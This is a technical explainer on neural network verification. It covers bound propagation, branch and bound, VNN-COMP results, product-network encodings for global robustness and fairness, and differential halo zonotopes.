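Neither zonotopes nor linear bounds are always tighter. At (0.7, 0.6), the linear lower bound of 1.2 is tighter than the zonotope's 1.175. For Urban's score A, whose real maximum is 3.5, the zonotope rule gives a tighter upper bound of 4, compared with DeepPoly's 5. A refinement called α-CROWN makes the lower function adjustable. Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can tune a separate α for each unstable unit by gradient ascent until the final bound stops improving.

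All these rules approximate each unstable unit separately. Urban lists later systems, including PRIMA (2022), that approximate several units together and so exclude combinations of outputs that cannot occur.

The extra precision requires more computation. For L layers of n units each, interval analysis needs on the order of L·n² multiplications, about the same as running the network twice. A zonotope may gain n generators in every layer, and each weighted sum must process them all, so the total work grows like L²·n³. The work for back-substitution from every neuron to the inputs grows at the same rate. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a zonotope needs 3,072 generators before the first ReLU unit.

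### Branch and bound

At the centre (0.38, 0.38), the two-unit network has score s = 0.76 and label B. The score never exceeds 0.96 in the ball of radius ε = 0.1, so the label is robust, but none of the three methods can prove it.

| Centre, with ε = 0.1 | Real range of s | Intervals | Zonotope | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.3), label A | [1.10, 1.50] | [0.90, 1.70] | [1.10, 1.50] | [1.10, 1.50] |
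| (0.7, 0.6), label A | [1.20, 1.60] | [1.10, 1.80] | [1.175, 1.65] | [1.20, 1.65] |
| (0.38, 0.38), label B | [0.56, 0.96] | [0.56, 1.16] | [0.56, 1.06] | [0.56, 1.06] |

Splitting the problem at the unstable unit fixes this. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the unit outputs 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 0.96. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit outputs its input unchanged and s = 2x₁, which is also at most 0.96. These cases cover every input in the ball, which proves the claim.

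Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero, and computes bounds for each. It drops the subproblems it has proved and splits the rest again. If it finds an input that gets the wrong label, the claim is false and the search ends.

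The bounds for each case have to account for that case's condition. The ball around (0.65, 0.5) with ε = 0.1 shows why, although linear bounds can prove this ball robust without a split. In the case x₁ ≤ x₂, the score is x₁ + x₂, and its minimum over the whole ball is 0.95, at the corner (0.55, 0.4). That corner violates x₁ ≤ x₂, so it doesn't belong to the case. A verifier that ignored the condition would be stuck with this bound, because no unstable unit is left to split.

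It can use the condition by adding a multiple of x₁ − x₂ to the score. Since x₁ − x₂ is never positive in this case, s ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β·(x₁ − x₂) for every β ≥ 0. Choosing β = 1 gives s ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1.1. β-CROWN builds such multipliers into its linear bound propagation and optimises them, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every subproblem.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because each split fixes one more unit as either zero or positive. Once a branch has fixed every unit, a linear program that minimises the margin either proves robustness on that branch or returns a real counterexample. In the worst case the search visits every combination of zero and positive units, so its speed depends on how early the bounds rule out whole branches.

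A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. At (0.65, 0.3), the lower bound from intervals is too low by exactly the width of the range of x₂. Cutting that range in half raises the bound from 0.90 to 1.00, which is only a tie with label B. Cutting the range into four raises the bound to 1.05 in every piece, which completes the proof. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. The verifier PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger ones.

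### What current verifiers can handle

The main measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample within that limit. Seven tools competed in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. They observe that the best tools are converging on branch-and-bound search with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

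The same design won again a year later, when α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances (94%), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, a new tool its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

These totals flatter the tools as a measure of image robustness. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, all of which the two leading tools solved. Other benchmarks concern controllers or databases instead of robustness. The image benchmarks are harder:

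| Robustness benchmark, 2026 | Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 89% | 89% | 55% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% |
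| Certified training | six convolutional networks | 60 | 63% | 55% | 27% |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its instances change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed the instances that a basic CROWN-style analysis could prove.

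On the transformers, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had also removed every instance for which an attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks in the same competition.

SuperSimple, a simple entry that does no branching, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither produces a proof. It solved 46% of all instances, about two thirds of them by finding counterexamples. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of branching, because the benchmark's designers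 had filtered out the images that plain CROWN could verify. On a benchmark of malware classifiers without this filtering, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

The certified-training benchmark uses networks trained to make proofs easier. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness claims about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. About 5% of the claims timed out overall, and 14% did for the worst network. The 60 competition instances were chosen to include many of these hard cases, so the 63% in the table understates how often a proof succeeds on such networks.

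A proof also doesn't mean the classifier is good. One of the networks classifies 84% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66% when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

A tool that implements a sound method can still give incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from another verifier, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN, although the count includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers run the networks with limited precision. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed the software used to check counterexamples and accepted small rounding differences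 in the outputs, but not in the inputs.

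## How does a product network reduce a two-execution property to an ordinary query?

The verifiers that compete in VNN-COMP take a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Global robustness doesn't fit this format because it concerns two inputs. Self-composition makes it fit by combining two copies of the classifier, with the same weights, into a product network that the verifier treats as one larger network. The product network's input is the pair (x, x′), and its output is the scores of both copies.

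### Building the query

Verifiers that work by solving constraints use two variables for each neuron, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. To build the product, the user duplicates every variable and every constraint and adds a prime to each name in the second copy. For the two-unit network this gives

```
copy 1:  a = x₁ + x₂      b = x₁ − x₂
         p = ReLU(a)      q = ReLU(b)      s = p + q
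copy 2:  a′ = x₁′ + x₂′   b′ = x₁′ − x₂′
         p′ = ReLU(a′)    q′ = ReLU(b′)    s′ = p′ + q′
```

Nothing connects the copies yet. The link is the requirement that the inputs lie within ε of each other, which for coordinate-wise distance takes two linear inequalities per coordinate. With ε = 0.1 and both inputs in the unit square, the constraints are

```
−0.1 ≤ x₁ − x₁′ ≤ 0.1      −0.1 ≤ x₂ − x₂′ ≤ 0.1
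0 ≤ x₁, x₂, x₁′, x₂′ ≤ 1
```

A constraint solver searches for one assignment of values that satisfies a list of constraints. It cannot directly prove a statement about all pairs, so the user negates the property and asks for a violation. For the asymmetric confidence condition with τ = 0.6, a violation is a pair of close inputs of which the first has confidence above 0.6 and the second has a different label. "A different label" is not a linear constraint, but it becomes one when the first label is fixed, so the user asks one query per label. In the two-unit network, confidence exceeds 0.6 when s differs from B's score of 1 by more than ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The two queries share all the constraints above and differ only in the last line:

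```
first label A:   s > 1.405   and   s′ ≤ 1
first label B:   s < 0.595   and   s′ > 1
```

Both queries are unsatisfiable. The sums a and a′ are never negative, so only the units q and q′ can switch between zero and positive, which leaves four cases. If q is positive and q′ is zero, for example, then s = 2x₁ and s′ = x₁′ + x₂′ with x₁′ ≤ x₂′. So s − s′ is at most 2(x₁ − x₁′), which is at most 0.2. The other three cases give the same limit, but a violation requires a difference above 0.405.

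An answer of "unsatisfiable" rules out violations across infinitely many pairs of runs. The values in any two real runs satisfy the constraints for the two copies, so a violating pair would give a satisfying assignment. This reasoning still holds if the constraints are looser than the real network and allow extra assignments, but not if they are tighter, because the query could then exclude a violating pair.

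A satisfying assignment contains both inputs, so anyone can check it by running the classifier twice. If τ is lowered to 0.54, the first query requires only s > 1.16, and the solver can return the inputs (0.59, 0.59), with s = 1.18, and (0.5, 0.5), with s′ = 1. The first input has label A with confidence 0.545, and the second has label B.

### The first attempt, in 2017

*Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early solver for ReLU networks, describes global robustness as a query over two side-by-side copies of the network and reports proofs only for small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give the encoding in more detail in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their condition requires every score to change by less than δ instead of comparing labels. A violation is therefore a pair of close inputs for which at least one label's score differs by δ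 or more.

Reluplex avoids much of the search over which units are zero or positive by ignoring the ReLU constraints at first. It solves the linear part and derives bounds on the variables, and these bounds often show that a unit is always zero or always positive. This works well in a small ball around one input. Over a large region, the bounds determine the state of fewer units, and the product has twice as many units. Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

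They therefore recommended, for the time being, a local condition that needs only one copy of the network and limits how far each score may move from its value at a fixed reference input. They tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units, using three values of δ. Without parallel processing, 13 of the 15 checks took less than 25 minutes, one took about two hours and one took more than ten hours.

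Katz and colleagues also suggest dividing the region of a global query into parts and checking them on separate machines. The parts must overlap, because the two inputs of a violating pair may lie on opposite sides of a border. Each query can ensure this by letting x range over one part and x′ over the same part enlarged by ε.

### Encoding labels and confidence

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues implemented their confidence condition on Marabou, a later solver also based on the simplex method for linear programming. Marabou accepts linear constraints, ReLU, maximum and absolute value, and it is complete for networks made of such piecewise-linear parts. It has no operation for "the label of x", "not equal" or softmax.

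The query must express that the two copies of the network assign different labels. Let M be the largest output of the first copy and M′ the largest output of the second. The first copy has label i if M − outᵢ = 0, and the second has a different label if M′ − out′ᵢ ≠ 0. Athavale and colleagues replace the "not equal" condition with two queries, one for M′ − out′ᵢ < 0 and one for M′ − out′ᵢ > 0. Only the second can be satisfied, since no output exceeds the maximum. They repeat this for every label i.

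Softmax needs an approximation. Dividing the numerator and denominator of its formula by e^zᵢ gives

```
softmaxᵢ = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all j ≠ i)
```

Let d be zᵢ minus the largest competing score. The sum has n − 1 terms. One of them equals e^(−d) and none is larger, so the sum lies between e^(−d) and (n − 1)·e^(−d). In terms of the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), this means

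```
Sig(d − ln(n − 1))  ≤  softmaxᵢ  ≤  Sig(d)
```

Athavale and colleagues print the lower bound with +ln(n − 1), which cannot be right. For three equal scores, d is 0 and each softmax value is 1/3, but the printed bound is Sig(ln 2) = 2/3. With a minus sign, the bound is exactly 1/3. This is probably a misprint, because the error formula in their appendix matches the minus sign.

The sigmoid is still a curve, so the method replaces it with straight segments that stay within a chosen error δ of it. The implementation uses 35 segments for δ = 0.005. Marabou cannot choose a segment with an if-then-else rule, but maximum and minimum can select the right one. The left half of the sigmoid bends upwards, so the correct segment at each point is the one with the largest value. In the right half, it is the one with the smallest value.

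### How the approximation affects the threshold

The approximated confidence is the lower bound, computed with the segments and reduced by δ. To find out how far it can fall below the real confidence, write α for e^(−d). The gap between the upper and lower bounds on softmax is then

```
α·(n − 2) / ((1 + α)·(1 + (n − 1)·α))
```

It is largest at α = 1/√(n − 1). The segments can add another 2δ, which gives a total error of at most

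```
b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ
```

An input with real confidence just above τ may therefore have an approximated confidence only slightly above τ − b. To prove the condition for τ, the query must use the lower threshold τ − b, or it could miss a violation. The soundness theorem of Athavale and colleagues also requires an approximated confidence above one half, which guarantees that the approximation picks the correct label. Together, the two requirements limit the thresholds that the theorem can cover:

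| Number of labels | Error b with δ = 0.005 | Lowest threshold covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.682 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.843 |
| 10 | 0.510 | none |

This explains why they restrict the method to networks with two to five outputs. They also state that two-output networks have no error, which is true of the softmax bounds but omits the 2δ error from the sigmoid.

Most of this loss is avoidable. For three labels, the gap is widest when the bounds are 0.41 and 0.59 and almost disappears near 1, so subtracting the same b everywhere lowers high thresholds more than necessary. The upper bound implies that confidence can exceed τ only if d > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). This condition depends only on the scores, and using it in the query in place of softmax gives a sound proof for τ itself, for any number of labels and without approximating the sigmoid. Some of the pairs the query returns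 may have a real confidence below τ, but running the classifier on them reveals this. For three labels and τ = 0.999, the solver would have to rule out violations with d above 6.9. Lowering the threshold by b would require it to rule out violations with d above about 2.3, which is a much stronger claim.

### The 2024 experiments

Athavale and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons on four tabular data sets. The networks were 71% accurate on German Credit (loan applicants), 77% on Adult (incomes above $50,000), 74% on COMPAS (the risk that a defendant will reoffend) and 94% on Law School (bar exam results).

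For German Credit, ε ranged from 0.001 to 1.0 and the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, with each query taking at most about a minute. A binary search for the lowest provable threshold, to the nearest 0.05, returned 0.75 after 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at thresholds above 0.5, and these proofs took 50 seconds or less.

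The German Credit result may hold only because no input exceeds the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues describe this network as robust "for all input distances" at a confidence of at least 0.75. If those distances are large enough to compare every input with every other, a single input above the threshold would force all inputs to have its label. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels, so in that case no input could be above 0.75. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can satisfy the condition vacuously, but they do not report how many inputs exceed the threshold.

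They used the same product network for fairness. The two inputs must then differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and be close in everything else, and a confident prediction must not change. The results were:

| Data set | Sensitive attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
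| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The last two rows show how much harder a proof can be than a refutation. A solver can stop at the first violating pair, but it has to rule out every case to prove the property.

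The COMPAS network has three outputs, so the softmax error matters. Athavale and colleagues treat 0.999 as the certified level, which would put the query's threshold near 0.828. However, they do not mention the ln(n − 1) term when describing the implementation, so it is unclear which condition Marabou checked. When they ran the network on the counterexample, its real confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range in between undecided.

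The same network had passed the robustness test at thresholds above 0.5. These results are compatible only if the robustness queries never compared people of different ethnicities. A change of category counts as a distance of 1, so any ε below 1 excludes such pairs.

### Making the query fit existing verifiers

Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a simple test on the output, but the set of close pairs is not a box. Boetius and Leue solve this by placing one small auxiliary network before the copies to generate the pairs and another after them to test the outputs. The user builds both networks by hand, without training, so that they express the conditions exactly.

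For the two-unit network with ε = 0.1, the first auxiliary network takes four numbers. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, lie in [0, 1], and the other two, t₁ and t₂, lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. It outputs x and x + t, after moving any coordinate of x + t that falls outside [0, 1] to the nearest end of that interval. This produces every pair of close inputs in the square and no others. Each copy of the classifier then processes one member of the pair. To check that the score changes by at most 0.2, the second auxiliary network computes

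```
v = 0.2 − |s − s′|
```

The product network has a box of inputs and a single output v, and the property to verify is that v is never negative. It can be built from ReLU units because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and minimum and absolute value can be written using maximum. Logical conditions can also be encoded, using minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". For fairness, the first network can generate one input for each value of the sensitive attribute, with a copy of the classifier for each input.

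The verifier must accept networks with branches that split and rejoin. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that already does, but they leave all experiments to future work. The construction makes existing tools applicable but does not make the problem easier, and the auxiliary networks add more ReLU units.

Another obstacle was that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, could refer to only one network. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in January 2025 that it therefore could not express hyperproperties without special tooling. Users instead merged the copies into one file in ONNX, the usual format for trained networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that merging stops a solver from sharing bounds between the copies. The merged file also differs from the file that runs in the deployed system.

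VNN-LIB 2.0 can declare several copies directly. Leaving out the version line, the limits of the square and the link for the second coordinate, the query for label A becomes

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))

(assert (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1))
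(assert (> (- Y[0] Y[1]) 0.405))
(assert (<= V[0] V[1]))
```

The line `equal-to f` requires both names to refer to the same model file. Roy and colleagues mention global robustness as a use for it, and expect solvers to become much more efficient by transferring bounds from one copy to the other. The user still has to negate the property by hand. The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no exponential function, so the user must either write a confidence threshold as a condition on the scores, as here, or have the network itself compute the confidence.

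Even when such a query can be written, a given tool may not be able to solve it. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in December 2025 and offered developers help upgrading their solvers. The standard defines subsets of the language that different verifiers may support, so a tool can adopt it without accepting queries with two copies of a network.

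### The cost of separate copies

For a network with n ReLU units, the second copy raises the maximum number of combinations of zero and positive units from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ, or from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰ for 50 units. Few of these combinations are possible when the inputs are close. In the two-unit network with ε = 0.1, the units q and q′ can differ only if x₁ and x₂ are within 0.2 of each other. A verifier can benefit from this only if it analyzes both copies together.

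Bounding each copy separately loses this information. Over the whole unit square, the zonotope of Athavale, Teuber and colleagues gives s the range [0, 3]. The second copy has the same range, so subtraction puts s − s′ in [−3, 3], although the real difference at ε = 0.1 never exceeds 0.2. More precise ranges hardly help. The tighter zonotope rule gives [−2.5, 2.5], and even the exact range of s, [0, 2], gives [−2, 2]. Subtraction combines s = 2, at (1, 1), with s′ = 0, at (0, 0), as if these inputs were close. Sharing ranges between the copies saves computation but cannot correct this error.

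A zonotope can preserve part of the link if the verifier writes x′ as x + t, as the auxiliary network does, and uses the same variables for x in both copies. With the tighter rule, the terms for x then cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

```
s′ − s = 0.15·f₁ + 0.05·f₂ + 0.25·e₃′ − 0.25·e₃
```

Here f₁ and f₂ represent the perturbation, e₃ and e₃′ are the error variables for the two copies of the unstable ReLU unit, and all four lie between −1 and 1. The difference is now bounded by 0.7 in either direction, which is still too loose to rule out the 0.405 needed for a violation at τ = 0.6. The perturbation contributes 0.2, which is the exact maximum difference. The other 0.5 comes from the two error variables, which the analysis treats as independent even though they belong to the same unit on nearly identical inputs.

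## How does tracking the difference between the two executions tighten the proof?

Differential analysis avoids most of the error that remains when a zonotope links only the inputs of the two copies. In addition to tracking both copies, the verifier computes a difference bound for every neuron, a proven range for the difference between the neuron's values in the two executions. It derives each layer's difference bounds from those of the previous layer instead of subtracting the two copies' final ranges.

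Tracking the difference works because two copies of a network can run in lockstep, so every neuron has a counterpart in the other copy. Only ReLU units that are active in one copy and inactive in the other need special treatment.

### The rules for a layer

Write Δ for a value in the first execution minus the corresponding value in the second. A layer's weighted sums are z = W·y + c in the first copy and z′ = W·y′ + c in the second, where the matrix W holds the weights and c the biases. Subtracting gives Δz = W·Δy, so the biases cancel. In the two-unit network with ε = 0.1, Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and therefore

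```
Δa = Δx₁ + Δx₂   in [−0.2, 0.2]
Δb = Δx₁ − Δx₂   in [−0.2, 0.2]
```

These ranges are the same wherever in the unit square the two inputs lie.

For a ReLU unit, let d be the difference between its inputs in the two copies and D the difference between its outputs. There are three cases:

```
both inputs positive:            D = d
neither input positive:          D = 0
one positive, the other not:     D lies between 0 and d
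```

In the last case, z is positive and z′ is not, so D = z, and d = z − z′ is at least as large as z. D therefore lies between 0 and d in every case, so the verifier can use the bounds min(0, d) ≤ D ≤ max(0, d) without determining which case applies.

Both of these limits bend at d = 0. If d has a range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the verifier replaces them with straight lines:

```
l·(u − d)/(u − l)  ≤  D  ≤  u·(d − l)/(u − l)
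```

The upper line runs from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, and never drops below max(0, d). The lower line runs from l at d = l to 0 at d = u, and never rises above min(0, d). If the range of d doesn't cross zero, max(0, d) and min(0, d) are already straight lines and need no replacement.

In the two-unit network, the unit that computes x₁ + x₂ is never off, so it passes Δa on unchanged. For the other unit, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, and the two lines keep D between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges gives s − s′ in [−0.4, 0.4], compared with [−3, 3] from subtracting separate ranges. Violating the asymmetric confidence condition at τ = 0.6 requires a difference above 0.405, so the new bound proves the condition using only interval arithmetic.

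Keeping the lines as expressions tightens the result further. The upper line is D ≤ 0.5·Δb + 0.1, which gives

```
s − s′  ≤  Δx₁ + Δx₂ + 0.5·(Δx₁ − Δx₂) + 0.1  ≤  0.3
```

and the lower limit is −0.3 by symmetry. The remaining error arises at Δx₁ = Δx₂ = 0.1. There Δb is 0 and the unit's outputs must be equal, but the lines still allow them to differ by 0.1.

### Why the gain grows as ε shrinks

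The table compares bounds on |s − s′| over the whole unit square for two values of ε.

| How the analysis links the two copies | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No link, separate zonotopes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shared input variables only | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Difference bounds at every layer, as intervals | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Difference bounds at every layer, as linear expressions | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Real maximum | 0.2 | 0.02 |

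The error in a single copy's approximation of an unstable ReLU depends on how widely the unit's input varies over the region, so bringing the two inputs closer together doesn't reduce it. The error in the difference rule depends instead on the range of d, which shrinks in proportion to ε.

Verifiers commonly link only the inputs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes two earlier verifiers. One builds a product network but treats its executions as independent. The other approximates each execution separately, then adds constraints between the inputs. In the paper's experiments, the second improved only modestly on verifiers that treat the executions as independent.

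Difference bounds can grow quickly with depth. With intervals alone, each layer multiplies the bounds on the differences by the absolute values of its weights, which gives 4ε in the two-unit network. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to 5, a bound of 0.001 grows to about 15.6 after six layers. The result is a Lipschitz bound that ignores where in the region the inputs lie.

Ranges for individual neurons limit this growth. If a neuron's input is negative throughout the region, its output is zero in both executions, and the verifier can set the difference to zero however large d is. Fukuda and colleagues describe this step in RaVeN, a verifier that starts from differences of at most ε at the input and applies the rules above layer by layer. A differential analysis therefore still analyses each copy, as well as bounding the differences.

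### From two networks to two inputs

Researchers first used differential analysis to compare two networks on the same input. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, both from 2020, bound how far the outputs can move apart when the networks have the same structure but slightly different weights, for example after compression. The initial difference is then zero, and the weights create the difference that later layers pass on. One formula covers both uses:

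```
(W₁·y + c₁) − (W₂·y′ + c₂)  =  W₁·Δy + (W₁ − W₂)·y′ + (c₁ − c₂)
```

When two networks run on the same input, Δy starts at zero and any difference comes from the other two terms. Those terms are zero when one network runs on two inputs, so any difference comes from the initial Δy, which can be as large as ε.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to global robustness with their interleaving twin-network encoding. It places two copies of a network in one optimisation problem and adds constraints between corresponding neurons in the hidden layers. Banerjee and Singh note that an exact encoding of k executions can need an integer variable for every ReLU unit in every copy, and that the solving time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables. Wang and colleagues therefore combined their encoding with approximations.

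VeryDiff, a 2025 tool by Teuber and colleagues, again compares two networks, but uses zonotopes instead of intervals. It propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, all with the same variables. Athavale and colleagues illustrate the benefit by comparing the two-unit network with an identical copy on the same input. Subtracting one network's zonotope from the other's leaves a possible difference of up to 1 in either direction, because each copy has its own error variable for the unstable unit. The difference zonotope starts at zero and stays there, which proves that the copies are equivalent.

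According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier work found differential analysis very sensitive to the property being verified, especially for classifiers. A difference bound cannot rule out a label change when the top two scores are almost equal, so it needs a condition that guarantees a margin between them, such as a confidence threshold.

### Three encodings that fail

VeryDiff always gives both executions the same input, so Athavale and colleagues needed a new starting point for pairs of different inputs. For each coordinate, they need one expression each for x, x′ and the difference Δ = x − x′, all using variables between −1 and 1. Together, these expressions should describe exactly the pairs in the region whose members are at most ε apart. Three obvious attempts fail, for example when x and x′ are in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1.

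One attempt gives x and x′ the same variable and the difference its own:

```
x = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁      x′ = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁      Δ = 0.1·e₂
```

The range of Δ is correct, but the first two expressions are always equal. Since Δ must equal x − x′, the encoding contains only pairs with x = x′. It omits the pair x = 0, x′ = 0.1, for example, so a proof based on it would be unsound.

Another attempt gives x and x′ separate variables, with x = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.5·e₂. Subtracting them gives a difference in the range [−1, 1], which is ten times too wide. A verifier could restore the limit of 0.1 after the last layer, but the wide range would already have loosened every earlier approximation. Writing the difference as a separate expression, 0.1·e₃, gives the right range, but the analysis no longer tracks how the difference relates to x.

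That relation matters because VeryDiff's propagation uses combinations such as Δ − λ·x. With λ = 0.5, the separate expression gives this combination a range of [−0.6, 0.1], but its actual range is [−0.55, 0.05].

The last of the three starts from x and adds a perturbation:

```
x = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁      x′ = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁ + 0.1·e₂      Δ = −0.1·e₂
```

This is the form x + t from the product network, without the step that moves coordinates outside the region back into it. It is sound, but x′ now ranges over [−0.1, 1.1], so the verifier may fail because of a pair such as x = 0 and x′ = −0.1, where x′ is outside the region. Shrinking the shared term to 0.4·e₁ keeps x′ inside [0, 1], but it confines x to [0.1, 0.9] and makes the encoding unsound again.

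### Halo zonotopes

The encoding that works splits the perturbation equally between the two executions. For a coordinate with range [l, u], centre c and half-width r,

```
x  = c + (r − ε/2)·e₁ + (ε/2)·e₂
x′ = c + (r − ε/2)·e₁ + (ε/2)·e₃
Δ  = (ε/2)·e₂ − (ε/2)·e₃
```

Both inputs share the variable e₁, which selects a common point, and each has its own variable that moves it up to ε/2 from that point. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of reachable inputs around each common point. In the example, the shared coefficient is 0.45 and the separate ones are 0.05. With these, the method computes the exact range of Δ − 0.5·x, which is [−0.55, 0.05].

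When ε is smaller than the width of the range [l, u], the encoding contains exactly the pairs (x, x′) in which both values lie in the range and differ by at most ε. The coefficients show that every encoded pair meets these conditions. Those of x add up to r, so x stays within [l, u], and the same is true of x′. Those of Δ add up to ε, so x and x′ differ by at most ε.

For the other direction, take any x and x′ in [l, u] that are at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it can serve as the common point if it lies between l + ε/2 and u − ε/2, the range that e₁ can reach. Otherwise, the nearer end of that range can serve as the common point. Suppose the nearer end is l + ε/2. Both inputs are at least l, so neither is more than ε/2 below this end. Both are also at most ε/2 above the midpoint, which lies below this end, so neither is more than ε/2 above the end. The same argument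 works for the upper end. For x = x′ = 0 in the example, the common point is 0.05 and both separate variables are −1.

Athavale and colleagues checked this result in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. For an input with several coordinates, the construction repeats for each coordinate, using three variables each time. With 561 coordinates, the analysis starts with 1,683 variables, compared with 561 for a zonotope that follows one execution.

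The difference rule fits this form well. When both copies start from the same region, the range of d is symmetric, say [−u, u]. The two lines then both have slope one half, and D = d/2 + (u/2)·e_new describes the strip between them exactly. For the two-unit network, this again limits s − s′ to [−0.3, 0.3].

### Checking the labels

At the output, the verifier has an expression for each score in each copy and for each difference. It must show that no choice of the variables gives the two executions different labels with enough confidence. For every ordered pair of different labels j and k, Athavale and colleagues therefore ask whether the following linear constraints have a solution:

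```
first copy has label j:     zⱼ − zₗ ≥ m₁      for every l ≠ j
second copy has label k:    z′ₖ − z′ₗ ≥ m₂    for every l ≠ k
link between the copies:    Δzₗ = zₗ − z′ₗ    for every l
```

Here m₁ is ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the smallest margin that a prediction with confidence above τ can have. m₂ has the same value for the symmetric condition but is 0 for the asymmetric one, because the second prediction may then have any confidence. If no pair of labels has a solution, the condition holds.

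The link carries the information from the differential analysis by requiring the difference between the two copies' scores to be a value that the third zonotope allows. Without the link, the solver could choose the ReLU errors in the two copies independently and move the scores far apart.

If a solution exists, the tool runs the classifier on the two inputs it specifies. The tool stops if they show a real violation. If the solution is a false alarm, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the analysis. With five labels there are 20 ordered pairs (j, k), and with six there are 30. To save work, the tool first checks whether label j can lose its lead in the second copy at all, and considers the individual labels k only if j can.

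In the first execution, label j leads label k by at least m₁, and in the second, k leads j by at least m₂. A violation must therefore change the gap between the two scores by at least m₁ + m₂, and the proof is finished if the difference bounds rule out such a shift. At τ = 0.9, the minimum shift is 2.20 for the asymmetric condition and 4.39 for the symmetric one, so the symmetric condition is easier to prove.

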